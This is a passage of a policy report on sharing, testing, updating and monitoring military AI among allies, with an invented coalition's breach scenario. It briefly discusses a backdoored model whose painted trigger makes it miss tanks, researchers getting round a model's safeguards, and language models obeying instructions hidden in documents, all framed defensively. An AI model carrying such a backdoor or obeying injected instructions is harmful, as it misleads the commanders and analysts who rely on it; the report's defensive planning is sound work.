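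The AI Partnership for Defense is a military forum that the Pentagon started in 2020 with more than a dozen countries. Its members, which include non-NATO countries such as Japan and South Korea, compare policies and practices. A forum like this can help testers meet and agree on terms, but membership doesn't commit a country to accept another country's test results.

Britain and Ukraine announced a military AI partnership on 24 August 2026. The UK Government's *Joint Declaration of Intent* promises jointly developed models, secure routes for data and computing power, and "joint assurance". It doesn't define "joint assurance", which could mean anything from exchanging reports to one team of testers working for both countries. The governments plan to begin with pilot projects and agree further arrangements within months. The declaration creates no legal obligations.

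The partnership between Britain and Ukraine could produce unusually good evidence, because Ukraine can compare a model's results with what happens in the war every day. The two countries may share the partnership's outputs with trusted allies if both agree. A third country that received a model would have to ask which part of the front the data came from and when, since drone tactics there have changed within weeks.

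Interior and security ministers from the Five Eyes countries, not defence ministers, made a statement about frontier models (the most capable AI models) at a meeting in Sydney on 25 and 26 August 2026. In the Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Five Country Ministerial 2026* (2026), they committed to work with industry on timely access to these models, partly to strengthen cyber security. They also discussed which characteristics of a model might call for more government scrutiny and shared lessons from national exercises. The part on AI doesn't mention military systems or oblige any country to accept another's tests.

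Two further arrangements from 2026 are mainly civilian. Digital Policy Alert's *Five Eyes cyber security agencies issued statement on cyber risks* (2026) records a June statement by the five countries' cyber agencies on the cyber risks of AI. In May, Australia and Britain agreed that their AI safety institutes would share expertise and good practice in testing, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026). Australia was still setting up its institute. Military testers could borrow methods from this work, particularly for the general-purpose language models that armed forces buy from companies that also supply civilians.

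| Arrangement | Military? | State in early December 2026 | Possible use to a tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUKUS trials | Yes | Trials held; few results public | Seeing a partner's model work on one's own equipment |
| AUKUS export exemptions | Yes | In force, with exclusions | Faster delivery of models and technical data |
| AI Partnership for Defense | Yes | A forum, started in 2020 | Contacts and common terms |
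| UK–Ukraine partnership | Yes | Declared; not legally binding | Possibly evidence from the battlefield |
| Five Eyes ministers' commitments | No | Communiqué issued | Possibly earlier access to frontier models |
| Australia–UK memorandum | No | Signed | Methods for testing general-purpose models |

### The American case for speed

Mutual recognition is easier when countries agree on what testing is for. The International Centre for Defence and Security in Estonia (ICDS, 2026) attributes the American shift towards speed to competition with China. In National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, President Trump urges the armed forces to take up frontier AI more quickly and to guard models against Chinese interference. The Pentagon's AI strategy has similar aims. According to ICDS, Europeans don't value speed for its own sake and care more about whether AI is safe, transparent and accountable.

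The American argument deserves consideration because a weapon that spends two extra years in testing protects nobody during those years, and the enemy may have changed its tactics by the time the tests end. In a November 2025 speech that Defense News quotes, Hegseth said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." In other words, the Pentagon will accept that some of its purchases fail in order to get working equipment to troops sooner.

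AFCEA's *DOW, DIA Stress and Invest in AI Needs for the Future* reports a comparison by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. He said that American artillery training assumes one coordination cell can handle 13 or 14 targets a day, while American forces in Operation Epic Fury were handling more than 1,000. This exaggerates the improvement because it compares one cell with a whole operation, and it doesn't show how many of the targets were correct. At a thousand targets a day, an error rate of 1% means ten wrong targets a day, so faster operations need better evidence about errors.

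Speed and testing don't always conflict. Stanley's own office, the CDAO, says technology is useless without trust and promises secure and responsible systems in which people make the final decisions. Its acting deputy head said in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that moving the office under the Pentagon's research chief, which some analysts feared would sideline it, has helped it work faster. In November 2026 the Pentagon renamed it the "Super Intelligence Office" without changing its mission, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026). But these promises are weak evidence for an ally if the people who should check them have lost their posts. The case for speed would be much stronger if the Pentagon had cut paperwork and kept its testers.

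Allies with different attitudes to risk can still share measurements. An American tester and a German tester can agree that a model misses one tank in ten but disagree about whether to use it. But if a country that values speed doesn't make the measurement, its ally has no result to accept or reject.

### NATO and EU rules

European countries could also end up with two sets of rules. The GLOBSEC US Foundation warns of "unmanaged decoupling" between NATO's and the European Union's work on military AI. NATO mainly wants allied forces to work together, while the EU puts more weight on its own industry and on control over important technology. If the two develop their data systems and testing frameworks separately, a company might have to test the same model twice and write two reports that are hard to compare.

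Twenty-three countries belong to both the EU and NATO, so in many cases governments would be creating the problem for themselves. They could avoid much of it by having both organisations accept one form of test report. GLOBSEC US Foundation proposes a common baseline for responsible AI and expects choices made in the next two or three years to be decisive. This is a warning about a possible future, and countries can already share a test report even if the EU and NATO haven't agreed on everything else.

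### Help from the country with the most resources

Small allies may accept American evidence simply because they lack the resources to check it. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said at a conference in Washington in September 2026 that NATO and Five Eyes partners "don't have the resources that we do" and also lack American experience and scale. The Next Web's *Pentagon AI chief says US allies lack the resources to keep pace* (2026), which credits the Guardian and Inside AI News, reports that Stanley's office is helping these countries avoid mistakes the Pentagon has made.

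Stanley is right about the money, since no European defence ministry has an AI budget on the American scale, as The Next Web notes. But an ally that learns from the Pentagon how to build military AI may also adopt its suppliers and technical choices, and then judge the result by the Pentagon's tests. It would then be accepting the same country's view at every step. C can avoid this without a large budget if it has a few hundred pictures that A has never seen, two people to label them, and permission to run the model. A larger ally could help most by sharing a list of the cases in which its own model failed, so that C's testers know where to start.

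## Planning for the loss of a supplier or a government's permission

Suppose A holds an election halfway through the operation, and the new government withdraws its partners' permission to use model A-1. B made B-1 from A-1, so B and C lose their vehicle model on the same day. If A also stops sending reports, the joint headquarters loses all three sources. Withdrawal can therefore be a common-cause failure even when the weights are unchanged and every test result is still correct. A company can cause one too, by going bankrupt, changing its terms or obeying an order from its own government. Tests and security approvals don't reveal this risk, because they assess whether a system works and keeps information secret.

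### Four kinds of control

Officials and suppliers often call a shared system "sovereign". The word can refer to control over the data, the servers, the updates or continued access to the model, and a country can easily control some of these without the others.

| Control over | Who can stop the service | How long it would probably keep working |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Whoever supplies new pictures and reports | The software keeps running, but a live picture of the battlefield is out of date within hours |
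| Servers | Whoever operates the computers, or a government that can give the operator orders | Minutes if an outsider operates them; years if the country does |
| Updates | Whoever writes new versions | Normally at first, then with growing risk as people find security flaws and the enemy changes tactics |
| Access to the model | The maker or its government, if the model runs on the maker's computers; mainly the user, if the user holds the weights | Minutes or hours in the maker's cloud; indefinitely with local weights, unless a contract or law forbids their use |

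If C keeps all its files at home on servers it controls but sends each question to a language model on a foreign company's computers, it can still lose the service within hours.

The location of a data centre is a weak guide to who controls it. Amazon, whose cloud NATO has approved for its lowest classification level, can keep a customer's files in Spain, where Spanish law protects them. But Amazon is an American company and has to obey American orders, and Spain probably couldn't run the service for long without Amazon's engineers.

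### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Until early 2026, Anthropic's Claude was the only AI model the Pentagon had authorised for classified settings, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon insisted on using the model for "all lawful purposes". On 27 February, President Trump ordered the government to stop using the company's products, and Defense Secretary Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and gave it six months to hand over to another provider, as Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026) reports.

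Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, recalled a "whoa moment" when its leaders realised how much they depended on one supplier. The Pentagon's version of Maven used Claude, and one of Reuters' sources said that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software as well as replace the model (The Star, *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software*, 2026). Military users were reluctant to give Claude up. The head of a contractor estimated that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months (Air Force Times, *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude*, 2026).

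The Pentagon moved faster than that. Michael said in June that it had completed about two-thirds of the change, MeriTalk reports. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes him on 10 September as saying that about 90% was complete and that the work on Maven had moved "months ago". The South Korean outlet iNews24 relayed a BBC report of 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products, later than planned because Claude was part of so many systems. The change therefore took about seven months. A smaller ally should expect to need longer, because the Pentagon runs the best-funded armed forces in the world and had several large American AI companies ready to step in.

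These figures show how much work the Pentagon had moved, not how well the new models did it. Michael said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster. But he had an interest in presenting the change as a success, and users can like a model that makes more mistakes. He also said relying on one model had been a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute.

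Courts have disagreed about the designation, which the Pentagon made under two laws. On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, permanently blocked one version as unlawful retaliation. She found that Anthropic had no backdoor access to models deployed in national security systems. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other version by two votes to one, according to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority accepted Hegseth's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation.

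In this case the users' own government ordered the change. The supplier did not switch anything off, and Claude went on working in many systems during the phase-out. But Hegseth's original announcement could have affected allies too, because it barred any "contractor, supplier or partner" of the American military from commercial activity with Anthropic. Read literally, it would have required a European company that sold radios to the US Army to stop using Claude in products for its own government. NATO was probably less exposed, because the models it has named publicly for N-MSS come from Mistral and Meta.

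### The suspension of two models in June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and was available only to trusted organisations defending computer networks. Three days later, at 5:21 pm Washington time, the company received a US government order to suspend access by every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic announced the same day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that it was disabling both models for all customers. It later explained that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Its other models kept working.

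The government has not published the order, but officials have confirmed the main events. One told Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent the letter (Bloomberg Law, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick later confirmed that the department had relaxed the controls (Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026).

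The reason for the order is less certain, because the public account comes mainly from Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable's safeguards and used it to identify software flaws. Anthropic tested older, weaker models and found they could identify the same flaws. The company has an interest in making the incident look minor, but anyone with access to those models could check its claim about them.

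Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* suggests that the Commerce Department probably used its power to tell a company privately, by letter, that it needs an export licence. The department has sent such letters fairly regularly about computer chips for China, but it had never used one to bar all foreigners everywhere from a product that had needed no licence before. Since the letters are private, an ally is unlikely to get warning of the next one.

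Access came back in stages. Some American organisations regained Mythos after the government approved this on 26 June. The controls ended on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic was still discussing with the government how to give more partners, including foreign ones, access to Mythos. The EU's cybersecurity agency got Mythos three months after the first selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). The suspension lasted less than three weeks, so it explains only part of that wait.

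Washington gave its own armed forces six months to stop using Claude, but foreign users of Fable had no notice. Before Fable returned, Anthropic added a filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also stopped harmless programming requests more often and sent them to an older model, Opus 4.8. An ally that had tested Fable before 12 June would have had to repeat at least some of the tests in July.

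A similar order to OpenAI would be more serious for the alliance. NATO's core institutions and national agencies in France, Germany and Poland use OpenAI's models for cyber defence. They could all lose the models at the same time, perhaps during an attack on their networks.

### Ankara, and a precedent in Ukraine

NATO's leaders met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July, a week after the controls on Fable and Mythos ended. Stanciuc described European frustration before the summit. The US government had alternated between restricting the models and widening allied access to them, and at first only a few countries, including Britain, could evaluate Mythos. EU institutions had openly demanded access. Helen Popp, Estonia's cyber ambassador, argued that AI was changing the threats NATO faces and that the allies could benefit from the same tools as their enemies if they moved first.

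The American argument has some merit, because a model that finds flaws in software can help attackers as well as defenders, and each new user adds a risk of leaks. But allied networks are connected, so a flaw that Estonia cannot find may let an intruder reach American secrets.

NATO's *Ankara Summit Declaration* commits the allies to "adopting powerful AI models", but it doesn't specify which allies will have access to them or whether one government can withdraw that access.

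Ukraine had already learned how quickly American support could stop. In early March 2025, after a public quarrel between the two countries' presidents, the United States paused intelligence sharing with Ukraine and suspended Ukrainian accounts on an American government service that provides commercial satellite images. The pause became public on 5 March, and the United States agreed to end it on 11 March after talks in Saudi Arabia.

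The pause would have left a vehicle-recognition model on Ukraine's own servers running normally but with fewer new pictures to search, even though no AI model was at issue. Washington aimed the pause at a country, whereas the June 2026 order targeted one company's products, and an ally needs different protection against each.

### How far NATO controls N-MSS

Colonel David, the director of NATO's Maven team, told SIGNAL Media that NATO has "full sovereignty" over N-MSS. He said NATO owns its data, keeps the system on its own servers in its own data centre and controls all software updates. Fiona Bradley of Palantir added that NATO owns the software and its staff operate it. Both have reason to defend the system, but the arrangements they describe would matter in a crisis.

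The claim is most convincing for the servers, because neither Palantir nor the US government could stop N-MSS by closing an account. The system runs on a classified NATO network, so it probably doesn't need regular contact with Palantir's computers. NATO could confirm this by cutting off outside connections for a week.

The claim also holds for data already in the system. It holds less well for new data, because NATO relies on its members for intelligence and much of the best satellite intelligence is American. If the United States imposed a pause like the one in March 2025, N-MSS would keep its existing files but stop receiving many new satellite images.

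David's control over updates lets NATO refuse a new version or choose when to install it, but NATO would find it much harder to write one itself. If the US government forbade Palantir to support the system, N-MSS would keep running on its last version, and unpatched security flaws would slowly accumulate. NATO also relies on American staff, since two US Army officers lead the small Maven team.

Neither David nor Bradley discussed continued access to the models. Mistral Small and Llama are openly available, so NATO can keep copies of their weights and run them without anyone's permission. It could not do this with a model available only through its maker's cloud. If NATO replaces its present models with more powerful cloud-only ones, it may get better answers but have less control over its access to the models.

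"Full sovereignty" therefore fairly describes the servers and the stored data, but it is too strong for updates. Whether it fits the models depends on which ones NATO chooses. The public statements also leave out the contract, so "owning" the software could mean a permanent right to run and alter it, or only a licence to use the installed copy.

### European alternatives

Admiral Vandier told Politico in 2026 that Europe had no real alternative to Maven. The Wald Brief's *Can Europe Escape Palantir?* quotes him as saying Europeans are in "a race" to produce something relevant within months or years, "not a decade". Vandier's answer to dependence on Palantir is to push companies to make their systems interoperable, so that countries can change or rotate suppliers. ICDS wants European allies to go further and build an entire AI ecosystem of their own.

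France and Germany have signed a declaration to examine a "European sovereign digital backbone" of cloud services, AI and data security, according to The Next Web's *France and Germany pledge to build a European rival*. They named France's Arcadia, an AI-powered command system, as the starting point. The French armed forces are already testing Arcadia. Their minister, Catherine Vautrin, told the French Senate in June that it would meet NATO standards and work as an alternative to Maven.

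European suppliers have also begun to take business from Palantir. The domestic intelligence services of both countries chose software from ChapsVision, a French company, to replace Palantir's. Poland's defence ministry signed a letter of intent with Palantir and then started evaluating European rivals, according to an unnamed source in The Star's *Palantir faces growing continental backlash* (2026). These decisions show that European governments will pay for an alternative. They are weak evidence that Europe can replace Maven, because searching a domestic intelligence database is a different task from joining military data across an alliance of 32 countries.

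A European system can also create a new dependence. The Next Web's *Berlin fears France’s Palantir rival is a new dependency, Politico reports* describes German unease that is more about Arcadia's suppliers than its software. Estonia or Portugal might feel the same about a joint Franco-German system. Still, if some allies used Arcadia and others used Maven, the alliance would be less likely to lose everything at once, provided that the two systems could exchange data. The alliance would have to pay for two systems and test the connection between them.

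A European model and a European platform protect against different losses. NATO can already run a French model on Palantir's American platform, but using a French model won't keep the system running if the platform stops.

### What the remedies cost

The table compares five remedies, roughly from cheapest to dearest for a small country such as C.

| Remedy | Main costs | If a government restricts one company | If a government cuts off one country |
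|---|---|---|---|
| Interchangeable models | A common interface, and tests of each model | Helps if a replacement is ready | Helps only if that government can't block the replacement |
| Escrow | Legal fees and storage; far more if C ever has to run what it receives | Helps if the agent may lawfully release the material | Fails if the agent answers to that government |
| Locally held weights | Computers, staff and security | Keeps the last version running | Keeps the last version running, without updates |
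| Second supplier | Two contracts, two sets of tests and more training | Helps if the suppliers are truly separate | Helps only if the second supplier is outside that government's control |
| Pooling among middle powers | Shared computers and engineers, and years of work | Helps | Helps, unless the pool depends on that government's technology |

Interchangeable models are worthwhile because their common interface makes every other remedy easier. The Pentagon's trouble with Maven came partly from software that Palantir had built around Claude. Models that share an interface can still behave differently, so they may need different reporting thresholds or differently worded instructions.

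Under an escrow agreement, a third party holds a copy of the weights, the program code and the instructions, and releases them to the customer if the supplier fails. This protects reasonably well against bankruptcy but poorly against a hostile order, because an export control could forbid the release. C would also receive a large file that nobody in C had ever run, so it should insist on a rehearsal in which its own staff start the system from the deposited copy.

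Holding the weights locally is the strongest protection against a sudden cut-off, because somebody in C would have to switch the model off. But makers of the most capable models seldom release the weights, so C may have to accept a weaker model, and it has to guard the weights against theft. A local copy also keeps any limits that the maker trained into the model, so it can still refuse a task.

Middle powers, such as Canada, South Korea and the larger European countries, can afford some military AI but can't match American spending. They could share the cost of computers and engineers, and fine-tune an openly available model instead of training a leading one from scratch. Each member should hold a complete copy of the resulting model. Otherwise the country that hosts the computers would gain the same power over its partners that they were trying to escape.

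### When a second supplier helps

A second supplier gives less protection if both products depend on the same base model or cloud. In an invented example, a supplier has a 2% chance each year of failing for reasons specific to it and an 8% chance of losing its base model, for a total risk of about 10%. If C adds a second supplier with the same risks but a different base model, C's chance of losing both in the same year is about 1%, provided the causes are independent.

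If both suppliers use the same base model, C loses both whenever that model goes. The chance is:

0.08 + 0.92 × 0.02² ≈ 0.08

C would pay for a second contract but reduce its risk only from about 10% to about 8%. The same calculation applies to a shared cloud. In a real case, customers lost Fable and Mythos, two separate products with the same underlying model, on the same evening.

Two suppliers in the same country can also depend on the same government's permission. A second American supplier would have helped in June 2026, because the order named only Anthropic's models. It might have been useless to Ukraine in March 2025, when Washington was restricting help to Ukraine itself. C should therefore record each supplier's base model, cloud and home government in the inventory. If a supplier won't disclose its base model, C shouldn't count it as an independent backup.

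### Testing the replacement before the emergency

An untested replacement can be worse than having no model, because staff will be tempted to trust it as much as the one they lost. C should therefore choose and test a fallback for B-1 before the operation. Testing it on a sample of C's own snow pictures would take 20 of the 29 tester-days C had left after its other checks, leaving only nine for unexpected problems.

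The fallback can perform worse than B-1, as long as C knows how much worse before A withdraws. If C knows that B-1 finds 90% of tanks in snow and the fallback finds 75%, it can plan to have analysts search the most important roads by hand. If it learns this only after A has withdrawn, it may already have missed a column of tanks. C also needs to know that the fallback has a different ancestry from A-1, or A's withdrawal could remove the fallback too.

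Security approval also takes time, 12 to 18 months if the contractor's estimate applies. C can ask the accreditation authority to examine the fallback together with the main model, so that this wait comes before the emergency. A later update to either model could make the comparison out of date, so C would have to retest the fallback from time to time.

The partners' agreement should give them a fixed notice period, perhaps 90 days, and the right to keep using the last version in the current operation. A government can break such a promise in a crisis, so C still needs the fallback. C should also rehearse the loss. One day a month, the headquarters could switch to the fallback without warning and measure how long the change takes and how many reports go missing. On another day, the analysts could work with no model at all. Searching pictures by hand is slow, but it doesn't depend on a supplier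 or foreign government, and analysts will lose the skill if they never practise.

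## Updating, monitoring and shutting off a shared system

Approval covers a system as it stood on the day of the decision. In the months that follow, B retrains the model, engineers patch the servers, winter comes and the enemy buys new camouflage nets. Somebody has to decide which of these changes need new tests, notice when performance falls, and stop the system if it becomes dangerous.

### Which changes need new tests

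It is more sensible to match the checks to what a change could break than to repeat every test after every change, which would take so long that B would stop making improvements.

| Change to the invented coalition's system | What could go wrong | Check before release |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on new pictures | Any of the model's behaviour may change | The main tests again, and a new search for backdoors |
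| A new reporting threshold | More missed tanks or more false alarms | A recount of errors, using scores saved from the last test |
| New software for preparing pictures | Marks may shift, or small vehicles may disappear | The stored test pictures, run through the whole system |
| New instructions for a language model | It may start obeying instructions hidden in documents | Ordinary questions, and documents with hidden instructions |
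| A security patch for the server | Usually nothing | A fixed set of pictures, which should give the same answers as before |
| A new region or use | The old evidence may not apply | New test pictures and a new approval |

Performance can also fall when the software has not changed, for instance after snowfall or after a satellite company replaces a sensor. An approval could therefore list events that trigger a new check, such as the first snowfall in C's sector.

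An average score can hide a loss for one partner. Suppose B-1 found 450 of 500 tanks in desert pictures and 27 of 30 in snow, and a retrained version finds 470 and 21. The overall score rises from 90% to nearly 93%, while the score in snow falls from 90% to 70%. Even 30 pictures can give evidence of a decline, because both versions were tested on the same ones. Suppose the new version misses six tanks that B-1 found and finds none that B-1 missed. If the two versions were equally good in snow, the chance that all six disagreements would favour B-1 would be (1/2)⁶, or 1 in 64. C would have good reason to refuse the update for its own forces, even if B adopts it.

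### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

CrowdStrike is an American company whose software monitors customers' computers for attacks. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 it sent Windows customers a small file to help detect new attack techniques, and the file made their computers crash. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) records that the company withdrew the file 78 minutes later. About 8.5 million computers had crashed by then, Microsoft estimated, including many at airlines, hospitals and banks. Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it but did not repair the others. It took until 29 July to bring about 99% of the Windows computers running its software back online.

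The new file required the software to check 21 pieces of information, but the software supplied only 20. When it looked for the twenty-first, it read past the end of its list and crashed. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that nobody had noticed the mismatch because earlier files accepted any value in the twenty-first position, so the software had never had to look there. All 12 automated test cases also accepted any value there. The program that checked new files before release was written as if the software supplied all 21 inputs, so it approved the faulty file. The company sent the file out partly because four earlier releases had worked.

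CrowdStrike already released its main software in stages, first to its own computers, then to those of early adopters. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. Neither safeguard applied to the faulty file, because the company classed such files as configuration data, not code. Allies could easily make the same mistake with a reporting threshold or a language model's instructions, which look like settings but can change what the system does.

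CrowdStrike has since extended staged release to these files. It sends a new file to a small test group, then to successively larger groups, and waits after each step to check for problems. It can withdraw the file at any stage, and customers have more control over when and where they receive it.

Staged release would have limited the damage from the faulty file. If the first group had held 1% of the computers, roughly 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million, and the company would have seen the problem quickly because a crash is hard to miss. A faulty model is much harder to spot, so the coalition has to measure performance at each stage as well as wait before starting the next.

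### Releasing a model in stages

In the invented coalition, B could first run an update in shadow mode alongside the current version. One of B's units could then use it, followed by the rest of B's forces and finally by C and the joint headquarters. The previous version should stay installed throughout so staff can switch back to it within minutes.

Each stage has to last long enough to reveal a problem. Suppose the first unit produces 40 reports a day and its analysts normally reject 10% of them as false alarms. If the update doubles that rate, they will reject about eight reports on the first day instead of four, a difference that could easily be chance. After five days they will have rejected about 40 out of 200 instead of 20. Chance alone would rarely produce more than 30, so B can be fairly confident that the update is worse.

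Rejected reports reveal false alarms but not missed tanks. To count misses, analysts could search a random sample of the images in which the model marked nothing. B could also insert old images with known tanks, as long as the software keeps the results out of the commander's live operational picture.

A cautious release can also be too slow. Four stages of five days take 20 days, and at the pace of drone warfare in Ukraine, an update to recognise a new drone could arrive just as the enemy stops using it. For urgent updates, B could shorten the stages and put more units in each, so that it still collects enough reports. Even then, C might reasonably wait for B's results, since it has fewer people to deal with a bad release.

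### Comparing performance across countries

Once several countries use a model, each can detect problems of its own by comparing its results with the others'. Suppose country C's analysts reject 30% of the model's reports and country B's reject 10%. The difference might be due to snow, but C's software might also resize pictures differently, C's analysts might be stricter, or somebody might have tampered with C's copy.

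The partners can separate these causes with 100 unrestricted pictures. Both countries run the pictures through their own systems, and both sets of analysts judge the results. If the systems give different answers, the fault is in the software, the settings or the weights, and comparing hashes will show whether the weights differ. If the systems agree but the analysts don't, the countries need a common rule for rejecting a report. If both the systems and the analysts agree, the snow in C is the most likely explanation, and C needs better training pictures.

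A fall in every country at the same time suggests a different cause, such as new enemy camouflage or an update that harmed all the copies. Returning one unit to the previous version for a few days would help tell these apart, because new camouflage would probably affect both versions.

These comparisons need a model from outside the family too, or B and C could agree perfectly while missing the same tanks.

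### Logs that partners can read

To investigate a fault, partners need to know which version produced each report and what happened to the report afterwards. B's full logs contain secret pictures, analysts' names and the places that interest B's intelligence service, so B can't simply hand them over.

B could divide each log entry into a shared part and a national part. The shared part would contain a random reference number, the time, the hash of the weights, the threshold and other settings, and whether an analyst accepted the report. The national part would contain the picture, the place and the user, under the same reference number. If C's staff saw something odd in entry 1204, they could ask B to check the national part without being told where the picture was taken.

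Even from the shared half of the logs, a reader can guess that B is preparing an operation if the number of entries jumps from 400 to 900 in a day. The coalition should therefore keep the shared logs on its secret network. B might also delay them by a few hours, although this would slow the detection of faults.

An intruder will want to erase the evidence. One protection is to include in each log entry a hash of the entry before it, and to send the latest hash to A and C every evening. Changing an old entry would change every hash after it, so the hashes would no longer match those that A and C hold. This reveals changes to old entries, but an intruder who controls the computer that writes the log can still add false ones, so a separate machine should keep the security logs.

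The logs also have to go back far enough to cover the preparations for an attack. UNN's *НАТО провело в Естонії найбільші кібернавчання в історії Альянсу* (2026), a Ukrainian news agency's summary of a Financial Times report, cites a NATO official as saying that preparations for the December 2025 attack on Polish energy and heating plants began about nine months earlier. A partner that deleted its logs after 30 days would have lost most of the records of those preparations.

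### A breach in the invented coalition

In this invented incident, B's security staff find that 12 days ago an intruder broke into the computers that train B's models. A few hours later, B released an update, model B-2, from those computers. B considered the update urgent and sent it to its own forces and to C the same day. B-2 has since produced 400 reports a day, 300 for B and 100 for C, so the joint headquarters holds 4,800 reports that it can no longer rely on.

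The partners had agreed beforehand who would decide each step.

| Step | Who decides | Invented time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The head of security for B's training computers | Immediately, on reasonable suspicion |
| Notification | The duty officer at B's defence ministry | 4 hours |
| Isolation | The joint commander for the headquarters; national commanders for their own forces | 1 hour after the notice |
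| Return to an earlier version | The same commanders, with advice from the security accreditation authority | The same day |
| Rechecking | The headquarters' intelligence chief sets the order; each country checks its own reports | Hours for planned attacks, days for the rest |
| Readmission | The accreditation authority for security; the operational authority for the model; each government for its own forces | None |

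B's head of security doesn't know whether the intruder changed the model. Getting proof could take weeks, with 400 more doubtful reports each day, so reasonable suspicion has to be enough to start the process. The duty officer should be able to notify the partners without asking a minister, because a minister might prefer to wait until after a parliamentary debate.

The first notice needs to give only the hash of B-2, the date from which B-2 is suspect and the action B recommends. A and C can then search their systems for that hash. The inventory shows that B sent B-2 to C, and C has to warn anyone it gave a copy to.

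Isolation should cut off as little as possible. The headquarters blocks new reports from B-2, and C refuses further updates from B's training computers. Analysts in B who search pictures themselves can keep sending reports, as long as their computers are separate from the ones the intruder reached. If nobody can confirm this, the commander may have to disconnect B's whole network.

B-1 is the obvious replacement, but the intruder could have altered B's stored copy as well. C still has the copy it received months ago. If that copy's hash matches the one in the inventory, C can use it and send it back to B. B must also check that the intruder was not already inside when B trained B-1, because 12 days is only the age of the earliest trace found so far. If B can't rule this out, the partners should switch to their unrelated fallback model. Either way, they lose B-2's improvements.

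If an analyst needs three minutes for each report, rechecking 4,800 takes 240 hours. Six analysts working eight hours a day would need five days. They should start with reports used to plan attacks that have not yet been carried out. If there are 60 of those, six analysts can check them in half an hour, and commanders can delay the attacks until the analysts finish.

If the intruder taught B-2 to overlook certain tanks, those tanks will be missing from the 4,800 reports, so B and C also have to go back to the pictures. Suppose the model examined 5,000 a day, or 60,000 in all. Nobody can search that many by hand in time, but B-1 can process them again, and analysts can check the places where B-1 marks a vehicle and B-2 did not. If there are 200 such places, checking them will take another ten hours' work. Some will be false alarms by B-1 that B-2 had learned to avoid.

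The headquarters also has to find the briefings, summaries and orders that used the doubtful reports. A record of each document's sources makes this possible for documents in the system, but officers who read a false report will still remember it, so somebody has to tell them it was wrong.

CrowdStrike's customers could stay one version behind on the company's main software. If C had done the same with the shared system, its 1,200 reports would have come from B-1, and its analysts could have helped with B's 3,600 reports.

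Before B is readmitted, it should remove the intruder and explain how the intruder got in. It should also rebuild the training computers from clean copies and train a new model, B-3, on data that it has checked against the inventory. Testers then repeat the main tests, and A and C search the weights for backdoors with their own tools. B-3 goes through the stages of release like any other update. B should not vote on its own return, but if the others refuse, they should have to give reasons and list what B must correct, as NATO's accreditation authorities already do.

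### Why B might keep quiet

B has strong reasons to delay telling A about a breach. Admitting it is embarrassing and may lead A to stop sharing its weights. It can also endanger a source. If B learned of the intruder from an intercepted enemy message, explaining how it knew could help the enemy work out that B reads its messages.

A short notice solves part of this problem because it gives no cause or source. But C would have to switch off a useful model on B's word alone, and could not judge whether other software from B was also at risk. The agreement could allow B to withhold the explanation for, say, 72 hours, and then require B to send a fuller report to a few named officials in A and C.

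B's security service may want the partners to keep using B-2 for another week so that it can watch the intruder without alerting them. This could reveal who is behind the intrusion and what else they have reached. It would also produce another 2,800 doubtful reports, and C's soldiers would bear some of the risk without having agreed to it. B should at least have to tell C's commander, who could quietly stop using B-2 for attacks.

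Punishing every country that reports a breach would encourage others to hide theirs, so it is better to penalise late reporting than the breach itself.

### The cost of switching off

Switching off a model in the middle of an operation can get people killed. Suppose 40 enemy tanks move through the snow each day. A sound B-2 would find 36 of them and the fallback model 30. If the intruder planted a backdoor and the enemy has painted the trigger on half its tanks, B-2 would find only 18. Let p be the probability that B-2 has the backdoor. The number of tanks it can be expected to find is:

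36(1 − p) + 18p = 36 − 18p

This falls below the fallback's 30 when p, the chance of a backdoor, is more than one third, so on this count the commander should then switch to the fallback. If the only alternative were searching by hand, and analysts could find 20 tanks a day, the commander should keep B-2 until p reached about 89%. A tested fallback is therefore valuable well before anyone is sure of a breach, because the commander can act on suspicion and still find more tanks than analysts would by hand.

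The calculation counts only missed tanks. If B-2 might instead report civilian buses as tanks, the commander should stop using it for attacks at a much lower probability. Nobody will know p exactly, but the calculation gives the commander and the security staff something definite to debate.

### Automatic disconnection or a commander's decision

An automatic switch works in seconds, at any hour, while a person might hesitate for fear of embarrassing an ally. It is the right choice when a signal has few innocent explanations. If the hash of the running weights differs from the approved one, or an agent tries to send a secret file outside the network, the software should stop that model or agent at once.

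A fall in accuracy is more ambiguous. Suppose a monitor compares the model's performance with its usual level every hour, and raises a false alarm in one check out of a thousand. That sounds reliable, but there are 720 checks in a 30-day month, and the chance of at least one false alarm is:

1 − 0.999⁷²⁰ ≈ 51%

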